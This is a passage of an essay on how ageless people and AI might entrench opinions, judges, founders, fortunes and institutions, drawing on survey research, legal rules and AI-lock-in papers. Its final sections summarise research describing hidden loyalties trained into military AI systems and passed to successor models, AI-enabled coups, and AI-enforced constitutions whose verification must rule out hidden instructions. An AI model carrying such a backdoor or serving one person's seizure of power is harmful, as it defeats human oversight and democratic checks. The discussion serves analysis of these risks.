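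opinion = b₀ + b₁ × year + b₂ × birth year

Here b₁ is how much the views of people born in the same year change with each calendar year, and b₂ is how much the views of people born in one year differ from those of people born the year before. Change within cohorts is b₁ times the years elapsed. Change from cohort replacement is b₂ times the rise in the average birth year of the adult population.

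Suppose b₁ is 0.5 percentage points and b₂ is 0.3. If the mix of ages stays the same for 20 years, the average birth year also rises by 20, and support grows by:

0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 20 = 10 + 6 = 16 points

Now suppose that nobody dies, and that the number of people reaching adulthood each year equals 1.7% of the original adults. After 20 years the newcomers equal 34% of the original adults. If the original adults averaged 48 at the start and newcomers enter at 18, the newcomers were born about 40 years later on average. The average birth year then rises by only (0.34 / 1.34) × 40, or about 10 years:

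0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 + 3 = 13 points

As long as births did not fall, replacement would continue at about half speed, but after a century there would be 2.7 times as many adults. If people had half as many children to avoid crowding, replacement would add 1.7 points over the 20 years instead of 3. If they had none, as Hans Jonas feared, it would add nothing.

The loss is greater for issues that depend more on replacement. When people die at the usual rate, support rises by 16 points in every row of this table.

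| Change within cohorts | Replacement with normal deaths | Total if nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 10 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 |
| 0 | 16 | 8 |
| −4 | 20 | 6 |

In the last row, people turn against the reform as the years pass, but each new cohort favours it much more than the one before.

### Same-sex relationships

Few opinions have changed as quickly as American views of same-sex marriage. Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* reports that support for a legal right to it rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. The sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach found that generational replacement accounted for only about a third of the change between 1988 and 2006.

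Support rose almost as much among older people as among younger ones. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* reports that between 2003 and 2013 it rose from 17% to 31% among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51% to 70% among those born after 1980. About a third of people who had changed their minds said they did so because they knew someone gay.

In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) applied Firebaugh's method to a survey question asked over a longer period. The share of Americans who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018.

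| Period | Change within cohorts (points) | Replacement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| Whole period | +27.2 | +17.4 |

If nobody had died after 1973 and replacement had run at half speed, acceptance in 2018 would have been about 50% instead of 58%. At the recent pace of 1.9 points a year, that is a delay of less than five years.

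The delay might have been longer, because the estimate assumes that people would have changed their minds just as fast with fewer young people around. Some of the gay people older Americans came to know were their own children and grandchildren, and young voters and campaigners helped make same-sex marriage a political issue. If a grandson persuaded his grandmother, Firebaugh's method counts that as change within her cohort, even though it took a new generation to cause it. It is hard to say how often this happened because, as *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021) points out, researchers know much more about who supports same-sex marriage than about what changed people's views.

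The earliest period, from 1973 to 1991, also differs from the rest. New cohorts were more accepting, while existing ones became less so. If new cohorts had replaced old ones half as fast, acceptance might have fallen slightly. However, the straight-line equation fits these years poorly, since its two parts add up to 0.2 points and measured acceptance rose 3.5 points.

Tolerance of communists and atheists also grew mostly for reasons other than cohort replacement. Davis's *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories* compared American surveys from 1954 and 1972–73 and found that tolerant answers had risen by about 23 points. About 5 points came from cohort replacement and another 4 from newer cohorts' better education. An ageless society could send older adults back to college, which might recover some of the gain in tolerance lost to slower replacement.

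### Most other views settle early

Surveys that reinterview the same people suggest that same-sex marriage is an exception. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used interviews with Americans who answered the same questions three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

When asked the same question again, people often give a different answer because they misread the question or have just seen something on the news. If someone has really changed their mind, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their view is settled and their answers vary around it, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

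For example, 2,259 people said in all three interviews whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all these changes were random, about half, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third interview. Instead, 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

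Kiley and Vaisey repeated this for 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. They found no sign of lasting change on 75 of them, and on no question did it exceed 5% of the sample. The type of issue made a large difference:

- Most questions about gender, family, race and civil liberties showed no lasting change, so opinion on them moves mainly through replacement. Many views on abortion were settled by 18.
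- All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Support for legal marijuana rose considerably too, but mainly through replacement.
- People of all ages switched political party and stuck with the new one. Whether they called themselves liberal or conservative hardly changed after 30.

Kiley and Vaisey think gay rights were different because the subject was constantly in the news and leading politicians were changing their positions. If so, public attention can speed up moral change among adults, but only on a few issues at once. *Blame it on my youth* adds that views on abortion and minorities tend to last partly because events such as becoming a parent or retiring don't change them. On some issues, opinion shifts through both generational replacement and changed minds. The web page *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* shows that both contributed to the decline in support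 for laws against interracial marriage, in proportions that varied over time.

These results probably make people look more rigid than they are. If everyone became slightly more favourable between interviews, Kiley and Vaisey's model would treat this as a shift in the average rather than as people updating their views. Firebaugh's method does detect this kind of change.

Small changes also add up. If a random 1% of people changed their minds every two years, about 18% would have changed their minds at least once after 40 years, and 63% after 200. Some of those changes would cancel out, but the overall views of an ageless population would still shift.

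Four years is also a short time to track someone's opinions. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer surveys that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. The disagreement may be partly about emphasis, since *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have asked whether people change when they should have asked how much.

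### Would people who never aged be as fixed?

As with older scientists, people's views may become fixed because of an ageing brain, long experience or social position, which here includes friends as well as jobs and reputations. A treatment for ageing would remove only the first of these causes.

Firebaugh's equation can't tell these causes apart. It can't even isolate the effect of age, because a person's age is always the current year minus their birth year. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* describes this as the central problem of the whole field. Let *p* be the effect of one calendar year, *c* the effect of being born one year later and *a* the effect of being one year older. The equation then measures only two mixtures of the three:

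b₁ = p + a

b₂ = c − a

Suppose that each year of age makes people 0.1 points less favourable to the reform in the worked example. Then *a* is −0.1, *p* must be 0.6 and *c* must be 0.2. If the cause is biological and a treatment removes it, 20 years without deaths would bring 0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 14 points instead of 13. If *a* were −0.3, there would be no real difference between cohorts, and curing ageing would restore the full 16 points. But if age matters only because of experience or social position, the treatment would leave the figure at 13.

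The timing suggests that brain ageing explains little. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* measured how well people's social ideology predicted their ideology ten years later, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The figure was 0.52 for adolescents and 0.82 for adults. In Kiley and Vaisey's data, several views stopped changing at around 30, decades before most people's minds decline. Even if a treatment gave a seventy-year-old the brain of a thirty-year-old, it would be a brain of an age at which many views have already settled. On eight questions, including whether elderly parents should live with their children, older people were more likely than younger ones to change their minds.

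In *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics argued that with long experience "fewer things shock or surprise" people, and that disappointment makes many of them less ambitious and more cynical. Society as a whole would therefore age in outlook even if people's bodies did not age. Cato Unbound's *Ageless Mortals* (2007) suggests that ageless people might have the vices of old age and the energy to impose them on others.

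Some evidence also supports social position as an explanation. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in public behaviour, such as going to church or joining a party, lasted longer than changes in private attitudes, probably because other people come to expect the new behaviour. They also cite research that gives social explanations for why attitudes are so stable in middle age.

Someone who lived for centuries would keep accumulating experience, but could also start a new career, move abroad or marry into a different circle many times. If social position is the main reason people keep their opinions, such moves might loosen old ones. As with scientists, the effects of experience and social position are hard to separate.

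### Whether new generations bring moral progress

Slower replacement is a loss only if new generations tend to have better values. William MacAskill suggests they might. In his essay for Forethought, he extends Planck's idea from science to morality and wonders whether moral progress needs new minds "trained from scratch", without too much pressure to adopt existing views. Longer lives would mean fewer such minds, and there might be none if parents or AI developers could choose their successors' values.

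Cotton-Barratt's fear of an ageless world dictator is a different worry about progress, because such a ruler would silence reformers even if older people could learn. Matt Brooks replied that what matters is the effect of longer lives from now on, when people tolerate tyranny less and can organise against it much more easily.

Changes in attitudes toward same-sex relationships partly support MacAskill's suggestion. Most of the change came from adults who revised their views, so progress did not have to wait for older generations to die. But before 1991, when few public figures were openly gay and there was little debate about marriage, only new cohorts were becoming more accepting. New generations may matter most at the start, before an idea has enough supporters for everyone else to consider it.

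Generational replacement can also weaken support for democracy. Claassen and Magalhães (2023) analysed 12 national surveys from 1995 to 2019 in *Public Support for Democracy in the United States Has Declined Generationally*. More than 80% of Americans born before or during the Second World War were likely to agree that democracy is better than any other form of government, compared with less than 70% of those born in the 1970s and 1980s. They found little sign that people grow more attached to democracy as they age. Support declined largely because more supportive generations died, so longer lives would have slowed the decline.

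The same decline has not occurred everywhere. An earlier study of Europe found only small differences between generations in most countries. *Generations and political change* (van der Brug and Kritzinger, 2025) reports differences on other issues, with young Europeans more supportive than their elders of European unification and of measures against global warming. Generational replacement does not inherently favour good values over bad ones. It spreads whatever values young people have picked up from their parents, schools and media, and now also from AI systems.

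### AI advisers that repeat what people already believe

Developers train language models on what people write and on which answers people prefer. Users then take advice from the models, and what those users write and prefer helps train the next version. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could lock a population into its beliefs, even false ones.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes private observations and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. This makes them more confident, which in turn raises the confidence stated in the AI's next report.

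Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, this is 0.81, so the echo dies away and everyone eventually finds the right answer. With both weights at 0.11, it is 1.21, so the echo grows exponentially. New observations arrive only at a steady rate and can't offset this growth, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer that depends on chance errors made early on.

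The threshold looks easy to cross, particularly in a large population. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. They add that fact-checking and the knowledge AI systems gain independently of people counteract the loop.

They also simulated the process with 100 AI agents playing members of the public and another playing a trusted expert, on four controversial topics from an online debating forum. Opinions converged near one extreme or the other on all four. This is better evidence of how language models behave when told to consult an authority than of how people behave, since people also talk to one another and sometimes ignore advice.

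The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models now several generations old. They measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. It turned downward at each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

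Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. The topics people ask a chatbot about could also become less varied without their beliefs becoming less varied.

If the loop proves strong, it would weaken the effect of replacement even if people lived no longer than they do now. Young people who learned their values from an adviser trained on their elders would start out with views closer to those of their elders, so b₂ would shrink. In the worked example, if b₂ fell to zero, support would rise by 10 points instead of 16 over 20 years.

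## Finding the posts and fortunes that pass on only at death

When public opinion shifts, voters can remove a president or a parliament within a few years. American voters have no such power over a Supreme Court justice, the founder who controls a large company or the owner of a great fortune. These people keep their posts or fortunes until they die or choose to give them up, usually because they are old. If people lived for centuries, a democracy could keep the same judges and owners for that long, even while changing its government every few years.

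### Seats on the US Supreme Court

The US Constitution lets federal judges serve "during good Behaviour", which in practice means for life. Congress can impeach a justice, but it has done so only once, in 1804, and the Senate acquitted him. Most democracies give their highest judges a fixed term or a retirement age. The Brennan Center's *Life Tenure for U.S. Supreme Court Justices Is a Global Oddity* (2024) compared average service between 1993 and 2023. American justices served 28.2 years, against 15.2 in Norway, which has a retirement age, and 12 in Germany, which has a fixed term.

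US Supreme Court justices served about 15 years on average before 1970 and have served close to 28 since, according to *Americans (And Some Justices) Agree* by Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for 18-year terms. Campbell's *Mortality with Meep* notes that justices still join the court at about the same age as ever, but that the age at which they leave has climbed steadily since 1940. Campbell disputes the popular explanation that justices serve longer because life expectancy has doubled since the Constitution was written, since most of that gain came from fewer deaths in childhood rather than longer lives for people who reached adulthood.

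As with academic posts, longer service on the US Supreme Court means fewer vacancies. Above the Law (2017) reported a simulation in which average service rose from 18.4 years over the past century to about 35 over the next, and appointments fell from 47 to 25. A president who served two full terms would have a 10% chance of appointing nobody. The consultancy Oliver Wyman gives the same 35-year average and puts the chance of a two-term president nominating a majority of the court at 3%.

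Those forecasts are for justices who grow old. How long ageless justices would stay depends on why justices leave. Of the 18 who left between 1971 and 2022, three died in office and 13 retired between the ages of 72 and 90. The remaining two, Potter Stewart at 66 and David Souter at 69, were in good health and wanted to stop. Two such departures in 52 years, from a court of nine, give a yearly rate per justice of 2 / (52 × 9), or about 0.4%. The table adds a young adult's 0.1% yearly risk of death.

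| Assumption | Vacancies in a century |
|---|---|
| Actual record, century to 2017 | 47 |
| Forecast for justices who age normally | 25 |
| No ageing, and 1% a year retire for other reasons | 10 |
| No ageing, and justices retire as rarely as Stewart and Souter did | 5 |
| No ageing, and justices leave only by dying | 1 |

At five vacancies a century, about two in three two-term presidents would appoint nobody. Two retirements are too few for a confident forecast, and justices might well choose to leave after two centuries on the court. But even at the higher rate of 1%, there would be less than half as many vacancies as are now forecast.

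Justices' control over when they leave may matter as much as the number of vacancies. In an argument summarised in Harvard Medical School's *Advances in Modern Medicine Affects Supreme Court*, two doctors, Dhruv Khullar and Anupam Jena, say that justices now have time to retire under a president they choose. Infectious diseases used to kill justices quickly, whereas chronic illness brings a slower decline. Death still upsets these plans. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal, didn't retire while Barack Obama was president. She died in September 2020, and Donald Trump replaced her with a conservative. An ageless justice could wait through any number of elections for a sympathetic president, so the seat's politics might never change, even though justices would still occasionally retire.

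Congress can get around a frozen court by passing an ordinary law to add seats. But it last changed the number of seats in 1869, and a court that each new majority can enlarge is not very independent.

### Founders who cannot lose a vote

At most companies the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Some founders avoid this by keeping shares with extra votes when they sell ordinary shares to the public. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company, but has about 61% of the votes because his special shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders can make proposals at the annual meeting, but he decides the result. Meta spent years resisting activists who raised children's safety at these meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic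 leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

Zuckerberg's death would not necessarily end this control. When Facebook first sold shares in 2012, it told investors that he could choose a successor to receive his control. His death would at least put a different person in charge, but he is 42, and without ageing that change could be centuries away.

Founder control is spreading. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that technology companies with this structure beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

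But three years is a short part of a founder's career. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue that even if founder control is efficient when a company goes public, the benefits may fade and disappear. The founder's skills may go out of date. If he sells most of his stock but keeps voting control, he bears little of the cost of his mistakes and has little reason to step aside. They propose that control expire after ten or fifteen years unless the other shareholders vote to extend it.

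Sumner Redstone, for example, controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS with about 80% of the votes and a tenth of the stock. He liked to say he would never die. He was still the controlling shareholder in his nineties, when lawyers argued in court over whether he was mentally competent. He died in 2020 at 97, and in 2025 his daughter sold the family's controlling stake to the film company Skydance.

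Sudden deaths give a rough measure of what investors think of an executive. Because these deaths are unexpected, the share price should fall if investors valued the person and rise if they expect a successor to do better. Jesus Salas (2010) found in *Entrenchment, Governance, and the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* that prices rose by about 7% when the executive had served for more than ten years and the shares had done badly for the last three. Boards had apparently been unwilling or unable to remove these people. Some of the rise may reflect hopes of a takeover, and the result covers only the worst cases. An ageless executive in this position could keep depressing the share price for a very long time.

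Anthropic's founders hold voting power through an arrangement with a built-in end. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and belongs to a holding company of seven co-founders. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this vote elects three of the seven directors, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. The founders own little of the company by comparison. Dario Amodei's stake is about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

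Lichtenberg reports that the special share disappears once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days, so five of the seven must leave or die. If all seven were 40 and stayed for life, the share would have an even chance of disappearing within about 42 years under the simple mortality model used earlier. If they stopped ageing and faced a constant 0.1% annual risk of death, the figure would be about 1,000 years.

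Resignations could still have the same effect as deaths. If each ageless founder also had a 2% chance of leaving the holding company in any year, the figure would drop to 48 years. According to Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026), the founders may name confidential, ranked successors. But the end condition, as Lichtenberg describes it, counts the original founders, so successors presumably couldn't preserve the share on their own.

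Anthropic has also planned for the time after its founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of them up for election at a time. The trust, however, has no expiry date. Zinner writes that its trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal and choose new trustees by majority vote. Five ageless trustees who kept renewing one another's terms could pick most of the board indefinitely.

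Even if no shareholder could dismiss an ageless founder, customers could still leave for a competitor, which was Ronald Bailey's point about Bill Gates and IBM. Founder control is more worrying where rivals can't easily catch up.

### Trusts that last as long as a life

Rich people have long wanted to control their money after death, and a trust lets them do it. The owner hands the property to trustees, who must manage it according to the owner's instructions. In the seventeenth century, English judges began to limit how far into the future those instructions could apply, and their limit became the rule against perpetuities.

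Under the traditional rule, it must be certain from the start that any right to the property will either pass to a definite person or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone already alive when the trust begins. A gift to "my first descendant to become a judge" breaks the rule, because that descendant might not appear for 300 years. A gift in a will to "my grandchildren when they reach 21" is valid, because the dead owner's children have all been born or conceived, and every grandchild will reach 21 within about 21 years of the last child's death.

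Lawyers stretch the period by naming a group of people and waiting for the last of them to die. Some British trusts name all the living descendants of a particular king or queen. If a trust named a dozen healthy babies today, the last would probably die in their nineties, and the trust could then run for another 21 years, or about 115 in total. If the babies instead faced a constant 0.1% risk of death a year, the last of them would have an even chance of living about 2,900 years.

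Some places no longer tie the limit on trusts to anyone's life. England has used a flat 125 years for new trusts since 2010, which would work just as well if nobody aged. South Dakota abolished its rule in 1983 and Florida now allows 1,000 years, so families who use trusts there can already tie up money for longer than any treatment for ageing is likely to make possible. The end of ageing would most weaken the traditional rule, which depends on people's lives. Even under that rule, an ageless owner might not bother with a trust, because the rule has never restricted what people do with their own property while they are alive.

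### One billion dollars over two centuries

Death breaks up fortunes in two ways, by dividing them among heirs and by exposing them to tax. The US federal estate tax takes 40% of whatever a person leaves above an exemption, which is $15 million in 2026. Suppose a fortune of $1 billion grows by 4% a year after inflation, with nothing taken out for spending. After *t* years a single owner would have 1.04^*t* billion dollars. Now suppose instead that the owner dies every 30 years, with the whole estate taxed at 40% and the rest split between two heirs. Each heir starts with this multiple of what the parent started with:

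1.04^30 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 3.24 × 0.3 ≈ 0.97

Thirty years of growth almost exactly cancels the tax and the division. The table shows the size of each share.

| What happens to the fortune | After 60 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, who never dies | $10.5 billion | $2,551 billion |
| Two heirs every 30 years, no tax | $2.6 billion each | $40 billion each |
| One heir every 30 years, 40% tax | $3.8 billion | $119 billion |
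| Two heirs every 30 years, 40% tax | $0.9 billion each | $1.9 billion each |

The gap is modest after 60 years but enormous after 200. Even if the rest of the economy grew by 2% a year, making it about 52 times larger after two centuries, the undying owner's share of it would rise almost fiftyfold. Real families use trusts and other devices to avoid much of the estate tax, so many are closer to the second row than the fourth.

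The sums leave out spending and bad luck, and both have ruined many fortunes. Cornelius Vanderbilt, then the richest man in America, left about $100 million when he died in 1877. When 120 of his descendants gathered for a reunion in 1973, reportedly none of them was a millionaire. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu found in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015) that only 34 of the 400 people on Forbes's first list of the richest Americans, in 1982, were still on the list in 2014. That figure makes fortunes look more fragile than they are, because some of the 400 had died and left their families rich, and others had stayed rich but fallen behind newer billionaires.

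Family advantage can also last longer than any particular fortune. The economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared the surnames of Florentine taxpayers in 1427 and 2011, and found that families with high incomes in the fifteenth century still tended to have somewhat higher incomes than others almost six hundred years later.

An ageless owner would avoid estate tax and heirs who divide or squander the fortune, but could still back the wrong companies or lose everything in a war. Suppose 100 ageless billionaires each had a 1% chance of ruin every year. After 200 years, about 13 would still have their fortunes, together worth some $33 trillion. Most ageless owners, like most ageless rulers, would eventually fail, and the danger would come from the few who lasted.

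### Capital after full automation

Wealth might concentrate much faster if machines could do all the work. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that fortunes grow ever more unequal until wars or wasteful heirs break them up. They think he was wrong about the past. A workshop with plenty of hammers and few workers gains little from another hammer, so as the rich pile up capital, returns fall and wages rise. Inequality from this source has therefore tended to correct itself.

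Robots that need no workers would remove the correction. Each additional robot would be almost as useful as the last, so returns would stay high and the share of income going to owners of capital would approach 100%. Trammell and Patel measure the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63. After full automation, it might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. It would keep rising if the rich saved at a higher rate and earned higher returns, as they do now.

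Trammell and Patel also expect fewer ways for a fortune to fall or a newcomer to rise. Founders of new companies now often overtake the heirs of old ones, but that would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems owned by investors. Spendthrift heirs would then be the main threat to a dynasty, and families could guard against them with strict trusts, perhaps run by AI managers that could not be persuaded to break the terms. They mention that owners who never die would entrench fortunes further.

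Longer lives would add less in this world than in the 4% example. At a return of 20% a year, a fortune grows 237-fold in 30 years, so even after a 40% tax, each of two heirs would start with about 71 times as much as the parent did. Other people's capital would also grow quickly, so the heirs' share of the total would depend on how much everyone else saved. But a family that was more willing to save than others could increase its share even if none of its members lived past 80.

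The argument has critics. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, scrutinises the claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to limit inequality. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that debates about the economics of AI often rest on unstated assumptions. One large assumption is that governments would keep protecting the property of a tiny group of owners. Trammell and Patel accept that a ruling elite with robot soldiers could ignore everybody else. They think redistribution would be easier than today if democracy survived, because the state would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work.

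Inheritance is one of the most attractive things to tax. About half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived as long as they planned for, so taxing it should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. But an inheritance tax raises money only when owners die. If billionaires did not age, a government would have to tax them while they were alive and could move their factories abroad.

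## Testing whether AI-enforced institutions would stop other kinds of change

Judges, founders and dictators who never aged could still lose their positions to a revolution, an invasion or a new technology. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed argument that AI could prevent these too. They argue that AGI would let people build an institution that faithfully pursued almost any goal for millions of years. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would build one.

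They worry most about what they call "global value lock-in". Today, powerful people and groups might come to hold many different values. After lock-in, all of these people and groups would hold values from a much smaller set and would be very unlikely to adopt any others.

### Keeping the same values for a million years

A written constitution records only a small part of what its writers wanted. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created. An AI system could spend years discussing such problems with an institution's founders, and people could still question a stored copy of the system centuries later.

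Stored files pick up occasional errors, but repetition corrects them. Suppose each copy of a single digit has a 1% chance of corruption between checks. If a computer keeps three copies and goes by the majority, it gets the digit wrong only when at least two copies fail together:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The risk falls from 1% to 0.03%, and five copies reduce it to 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy every computer in a building, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world.

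The AI must also act on the values it stores. Getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend is called alignment, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. But they think lock-in needs only an easier version, because human-level systems would be enough. An institution that already dominated the world could ban competing AI, so its own AI could be slow and expensive. The founders could also accept an imperfect match with their values, since their alternative is to trust many generations of heirs.

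Even a well-aligned system might change as it learns. Error correction keeps a file intact, but it doesn't stop an AI from drawing new conclusions from accurate information. For hard cases, the institution could start up the original system, which has had no time to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also give several copies the evidence in different orders and have them compare their answers. For routine work, it could reset systems often and have less experienced copies check the others. A majority vote among many copies would cancel out random drift.

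Some questions might still divide the copies or make them doubt the institution's principles. A cautious enough institution could refuse to consider those questions. At the extreme, it could stop work on philosophy, and even on new technology, to avoid situations its founders had not foreseen.

Finnveden and his co-authors consider their case solid for storing information and fending off outside threats. They are less sure about alignment and drift, though they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by stagnating. They think there is at least a 20% chance that a society could stay stable for trillions of years.

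### Which causes of turnover would disappear

The paper's four past sources of instability don't all depend on AI to the same degree. The table splits rebellion into army mutinies and public uprisings, as the paper does, because they are different problems.

| Source of instability | What AI would change | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death | AI systems don't age, and backup copies survive accidents | AI systems hold power, or medicine stops rulers from ageing |
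| Revolt by soldiers or officials | AI systems do their jobs | The AI systems stay loyal |
| Revolt by the public | Surveillance becomes cheap and loyal AI systems outnumber people | The regime is far stronger than its population |
| Foreign intervention | Very little directly | One power or alliance dominates the world |
| New technology that favours new values | A dominant group could absorb inventions without losing its lead | That group already dominates, or major inventions have ended |

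Other countries can bring about change through military threats or subtler influence. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Faithful AI officials in one country would not prevent either kind of pressure.

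Surveillance looks affordable. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. At that rate, watching one person around the clock would have cost $87,600 a year. Computing prices had been falling by somewhere between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, which would bring the yearly cost down to between about $300 and $15,000 by 2032. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone this closely, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space. They are least sure about hacking, because a single attack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power.

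### What happens when rulers don't need people

A ruler needs other people to enforce his orders. An order to fire on protesters passes from a minister to generals, officers and finally soldiers, and it fails if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent for an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, but the unit didn't attack and their coup collapsed within three days. Officials can also resist more quietly, by working slowly, leaking plans or looking after their own interests. A ruler has to keep many of these people content, which is why Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built their theory around the supporters he needs.

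*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this limit and let a few people do what once took the cooperation of thousands. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems built to obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys, and those systems might pass it on when they help build their successors. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

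The danger extends to democracies, whose armies are too large and varied for most plotters to win over. Human soldiers each decide whether to follow an illegal order, but copies of one AI model may well all make the same decision. A model trained to refuse illegal orders could protect a constitution better than human soldiers do, but if the developers had trained it to obey one man, nobody in the chain of command would be left to object.

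The ruler would be taking a risk too. He would have to trust the AI with his weapons before he could be sure of its loyalty, and by then there might be no human army left to protect him from it.

### A constitution enforced by AI

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines a concrete case in which one country, company or alliance dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants to fix a constitution for good. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. Every military and police robot must obey the constitution, refer disputes to this AGI and stop anyone from building robots that wouldn't do the same. The dominant power stores copies of the AGI in many places and occasionally reloads the original to check whether the working versions have drifted.

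An AI-enforced constitution could be liberal. MacAskill suggests that the American founders' ideas might shape the very long run if the United States reached superintelligence first and built such institutions on them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that an institution could be stable against everything except changes it allowed, such as the results of votes.

Two rival countries could bind themselves in the same way, by each building its military and police AI to obey their treaty as well as its own law. Today a government can break a treaty ten years after signing it, but it couldn't if its own forces refused to break it. MacAskill thinks both sides would often want such a treaty, because it would spare them the damage of a war or a trade conflict.

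The difficulty is verification. Each country would have to be sure that every soldier-robot on the other side would follow the treaty and had no hidden instruction to abandon it on a given date. That would take far better interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI system) than exists now. Each country would also have to let its rival inspect its weapons very closely. MacAskill claims only that this would be possible in principle.

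MacAskill expects better forecasting to let rulers avoid the mistakes that brought down many of their predecessors. An end to major inventions, together with either a single dominant power or very strong defences, would remove the remaining sources of change. Defenders had the advantage in the age of castles and in the trenches of the First World War, but new weapons ended it each time. He thinks a future advantage might last because weapons would eventually stop improving.

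It matters a great deal whether a constitution is fixed before or after invention ends, because one fixed before would have to survive every invention still to come. MacAskill answers that AI could speed up research so much that one country's small lead would soon become overwhelming. This is probably the most important assumption in his version, and it concerns the pace of technology more than how faithfully AI would enforce the constitution.

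### Large systems tend to decay

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that anything so large would last. In *Will World Government Rot?* he points out that big computer programs become harder to change as programmers add features, because each part comes to depend on many others. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but eventually people nearly always discard the program and write a new one. Legal systems become tangled similarly, although rulers such as Justinian have occasionally simplified them. Older companies grow more slowly, industries dominated by a few firms innovate less, and empires fall. Hanson later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states grew more fragile with age.

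One explanation, from the economist Mancur Olson as summarised by Econlib, is that the longer a society is stable, the more interest groups form to win government favours and protection from competition. Historically, clearing these groups away has often taken a disaster on the scale of a lost war.

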